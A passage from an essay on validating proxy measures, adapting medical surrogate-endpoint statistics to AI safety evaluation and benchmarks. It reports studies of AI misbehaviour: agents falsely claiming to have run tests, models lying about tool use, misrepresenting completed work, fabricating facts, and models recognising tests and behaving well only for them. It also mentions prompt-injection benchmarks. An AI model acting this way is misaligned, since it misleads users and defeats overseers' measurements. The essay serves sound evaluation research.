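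Here the intervention affects honesty without going through the proxy. The paradox can also arise when proxy and outcome share a cause, or when an intervention improves the proxy on most tasks but worsens it on the few where the proxy matters most. Something close to it happened in Anwar and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor flagged far more answers even as cheating became much rarer.

### Prentice's conditions

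In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test that a proxy should pass before it replaces the outcome. Researchers usually apply it as four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the proxy.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The proxy predicts the outcome.
4. Among cases with the same value of the proxy, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

The last condition is the demanding one. With T for treatment, S for the proxy and Y for the outcome, it requires

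P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this condition excludes any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome and any effect through an unmeasured variable. Vague reports fail the condition because precise reports are false 1.25% of the time in the control arm and 3% in the treated arm, so the outcome still depends on the treatment after accounting for the proxy.

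Checking this requires true outcomes from both arms, which the experimenter lacks. It also requires a large trial, because failing to find a remaining difference doesn't show that none exists. With 500 tasks per arm, the experimenter would miss the difference between 1.25% and 3% more than half the time, and the proxy might seem to pass.

The condition can also reject a good proxy. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half hard, and the agent skips the test suite on 20% of each. When it skips, it makes a false claim on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. An intervention halves skipping on easy tasks and changes nothing else, so it affects false claims only through skipping. But among runs that skip the suite, the rate of false claims is 20% in the control arm and 23% in the treated arm, because a larger share of the treated runs are on hard tasks. Comparing only these runs is the same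 mistake as comparing only the rollouts that don't mention a test. Margueritte and colleagues use a version of the condition that compares cases with the same pre-treatment features. It gives the right answer here if the experimenter has recorded which tasks are hard.

Validating a proxy for one intervention does not validate it for others, because a different intervention can affect the outcome by a different path, as the training in precise writing did.

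### The proportion explained

Few proxies capture the whole effect, so in 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of it they capture. If Δ is the treatment's total effect on the outcome and Δ_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the proxy, the proportion explained is

PE = (Δ − Δ_S) / Δ

If an intervention lowers false reports from 2% to 1%, and the change in the proxy accounts for 0.7 percentage points of that drop, the proportion explained is 70%.

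Δ is usually uncertain. With 2,300 tasks per arm, the 95% interval for a 1-point drop runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Even if the experimenter knew the 0.7 exactly, the proportion explained could be anywhere from 41% to 233%. A trial large enough to show that an intervention works is therefore much too small to show how much of its effect a proxy captures.

Judging by the 233%, the proportion explained isn't really a proportion. It can also be negative. In the example with vague reports, the change in the proxy predicts a fall of 0.56 points while the true rate rises by 1.1, which gives −51%. A value of 100% is ambiguous too, because it could mean that no other path exists or that two other paths cancel out, and the next intervention may affect only one of those two.

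### Agreement across many trials

A more direct check is to collect many trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, and test whether the treatments that improved one also improved the other. For trial i, let Δ_S,i be the effect on the proxy and Δ_Y,i the effect on the outcome. The analyst fits a line

Δ_Y,i = a + b·Δ_S,i + eᵢ

and measures how much of the variation in Δ_Y the line explains. A good proxy gives points close to the line, and a line that passes near zero, so that no effect on the proxy means no effect on the outcome. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, to separate it from the correlation between proxy and outcome in individual patients. Extra heartbeats predicted death in individuals, but a trial-level plot would have placed encainide and flecainide far from where that correlation suggested.

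This comes closest to what an experimenter wants to know, but it takes many trials. If the effects correlate at 0.8 across ten trials, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.95. The result also applies only to treatments like those tested. A proxy that works for ten added instructions may fail for an edit to the model's activations.

Chance can also make effects on the proxy and the outcome agree across trials. When the same patients supply both measurements, a treated arm that happens to include healthier people will look better on both. If none of the treatments works and the two measures correlate at 0.5 among individuals, the estimated effects will also correlate at about 0.5 across trials. An analyst can subtract the part of this correlation that sampling error explains. More simply, AI experimenters can measure the proxy on one set of tasks and the outcome on another.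 They can also run far more trials than doctors can, at least for failures whose true rate they can measure.

### Learning a proxy from data

Researchers can combine several proxies into a score instead of testing them one at a time. They usually fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the candidate proxies. Margueritte and colleagues explain that the best predictor can be a poor endpoint because it may give most weight to variables that predict the outcome but don't respond to treatment, or that share a cause with the outcome.

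Matching the average effect on the outcome isn't enough to validate a proxy, because almost any variable the intervention changes can be rescaled to match. If an intervention shortens reports by an average of 50 words and lowers the rate of false reports by 1 percentage point, a proxy that counts each word as 0.02 percentage points reproduces that effect exactly, even though length has nothing to do with honesty.

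Margueritte and colleagues instead require the effects to match for each kind of case. If X stands for a case's pre-treatment features, they look for the score f(S) that minimises

E[(τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X))²]

where τ_Y(X) is the effect on the outcome for cases with features X, and τ_f(X) is the effect on the score. Their more successful method uses past data to fit one model that predicts the outcome from features and proxies, and another that predicts how the treatment changes the proxies. It then simulates each case's proxies with and without treatment, and chooses the score whose simulated change best matches the predicted change in the outcome. In one set of simulations with a true effect of 18.54, this method had an average error of 0.03, compared with 1.63 for an ordinary linear regression.

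The test on real data is less decisive. It used a trial of an early-childhood programme for premature babies, with development measures up to 24 months as proxies for IQ at 36 months. Margueritte and colleagues learned the score on 70% of the children and tested it on the rest, where the programme had raised IQ by 6.47 points. Their method gave an estimate of 5.49 points, and ordinary regression gave 5.41. The typical errors over resampled data were 1.35 and 1.98 points respectively, but the intervals around them overlap almost completely. Both parts of the data came from the same trial, so the test doesn't show whether the score would work for a different programme. The method also assumes Prentice's last condition, that the proxies capture the entire effect.

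### Proxies that work in one population and not another

A proxy can also stop working when the cases change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework*, criticise existing validation methods for treating validity as a property of the whole population. The FDA's accelerated approval can rest on a proxy such as tumour shrinkage, and they report that the agency has withdrawn accelerated approval from 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them after 2020. That count leaves out the approvals that held up, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

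Li and colleagues' main example is gefitinib, a lung cancer drug approved in 2003 because tumours shrank in about 10.6% of patients. Later trials found no survival benefit overall, but they write that patients whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene had much higher response rates and clearly improved survival. This is weak evidence that the validity of tumour shrinkage as a proxy for survival varied, because a drug that works only in patients with the mutation will have a small average effect on both measures and a large effect on both in that group. Li and colleagues point out that an effect which varies between patients doesn't invalidate a proxy. The proxy fails only if the same amount of shrinkage means longer survival in one group and not in another.

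The method estimates how much of the treatment's effect passes through the proxy for each kind of patient, then groups patients with similar results. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the proxy and survival, which randomising the treatment does not guarantee. AI experimenters can sometimes avoid this assumption by setting the proxy themselves. For example, they could run the test suite automatically on a random half of tasks and measure how much that alone reduces false claims.

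If frail patients have worse proxies and worse outcomes in both arms of a trial, the proxy will predict the outcome well even if a change in one has no bearing on a change in the other. To tell whether the changes are linked, researchers would have to see the same patient with and without treatment. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers a broad class of relationships between the two arms that the data allow, and calculates how much of the variation in individual effects the proxy explains under the least favourable one. If the data are compatible with the proxy improving while patients get worse, this measure shrinks towards zero.

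With a language model, running each input many times in both arms avoids much of this uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues also use reweighting to apply results to a new population, assuming that people with the same recorded features would respond the same way in both populations. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a proxy validated on one model will work on the next. This is doubtful if developers have since trained the model to score better on that proxy.

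### What safety benchmarks stand in for

Most AI safety benchmarks have not been validated this way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 (38%) base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. Even those 79 may lack evidence that their scores predict harm, because a regulation can define a harm without linking it to any score. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which a set of prompts stands in for safety and a score stands in for behaviour on those prompts. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

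As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual prompts. Sexual requests are also over 100 times as common, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 in 100,000 for sexual content. (The printed figures for violence and sexual content don't follow from the paper's inputs. The formula gives about 150 in 100,000 for violence, which puts it below sexual content, the reverse of the printed order.) Estimated exposure is more useful than a refusal score, but it assumes that real requests are as harmful as benchmark prompts.

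If several benchmarks measured the same thing, they would at least rank models similarly. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for agents on 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge a model labels records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and the table gives the share of safe records it labels correctly. InjecAgent measures resistance to instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads, and AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. Higher scores are safer:

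| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |

The disagreement between the benchmarks means that none of them can stand in for safety in general. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of them is invalid, since they test different behaviours. An intervention could also raise some of these scores without making a model safer. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so making an agent less competent would improve its score. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. A model that flagged every record would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower than that, although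 all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can mislead. Among the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Among all 18, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude, positive or negative.

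### Predicting behaviour after release

To validate a benchmark at the trial level, researchers would have to compare changes in its score with changes in real use. The nearest published attempt comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the technique that OpenAI later used on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
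2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The simulated replies are a proxy for the outcome, which is the replies after release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after its release but before anyone on the team saw the actual rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

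They compared the method with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where the actual rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

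Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Having a test set too small to register failures is a weakness, but a different one from predicting the wrong direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

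Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The results didn't support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis was more favourable (p = 0.20), partly because someone had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The other comparison, with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors after seeing the outcomes.

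Four of the 20 forecasts show how uneven the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low and implied a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

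Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across the three releases. The correlation is high largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, but the old rates from GPT-5.2 correlate almost as well, at about 0.87. Judging an intervention depends on predicting the change in rates, and the forecast and actual changes from GPT-5.2 correlate at only about 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Predicting rates differs from predicting changes in the same way that individual-level surrogacy differs from trial-level surrogacy.

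To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the rates in the regenerated replies and the actual rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the live product, and has since changed that software.

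Agents are harder to simulate, because the result of each command depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate command results in about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. Another model, shown a real and an imitated continuation, mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other records.

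Real conversations also look less like tests to a model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A forecast based on such conversations is therefore less likely to be wrong because the model recognized a test and behaved well for it.

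However, the study is small for a trial-level validation. It covers three releases, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the same release are not 20 independent trials. Each release also bundled many changes, and nobody randomly assigned users to the old or new model. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. To follow the medical method more closely, a study would forecast the effects of many separate interventions by simulation, then test each one on a random share of real conversations.

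A larger study would still have the problem that one grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the old model misrepresents its work in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches 80 of them. The new model does so in 200, but these are harder to detect, and the grader catches only 40. The simulation forecasts that the problem will halve. After release, the same grader counts 40 per 100,000, so the forecast looks perfect even though the problem has doubled. Comparing forecasts with outcomes exposed the calculator error because the simulation differed from the live product, but this comparison can't expose an error that is the same in both.

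False alarms carry over in the same way. For five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4's measured rate was between 10 and 20 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, more than half of the flags for these five kinds would have been false, both before and after release.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from an imperfect grader, and that detecting deception often depends on whether the model's intent is visible in its reasoning. An independent check would need experts to label replies from both the simulation and real use. Even for misrepresented work, one of the more common failures, 500 randomly chosen replies would contain only one or two cases the grader had flagged, and an unknown number it had missed.
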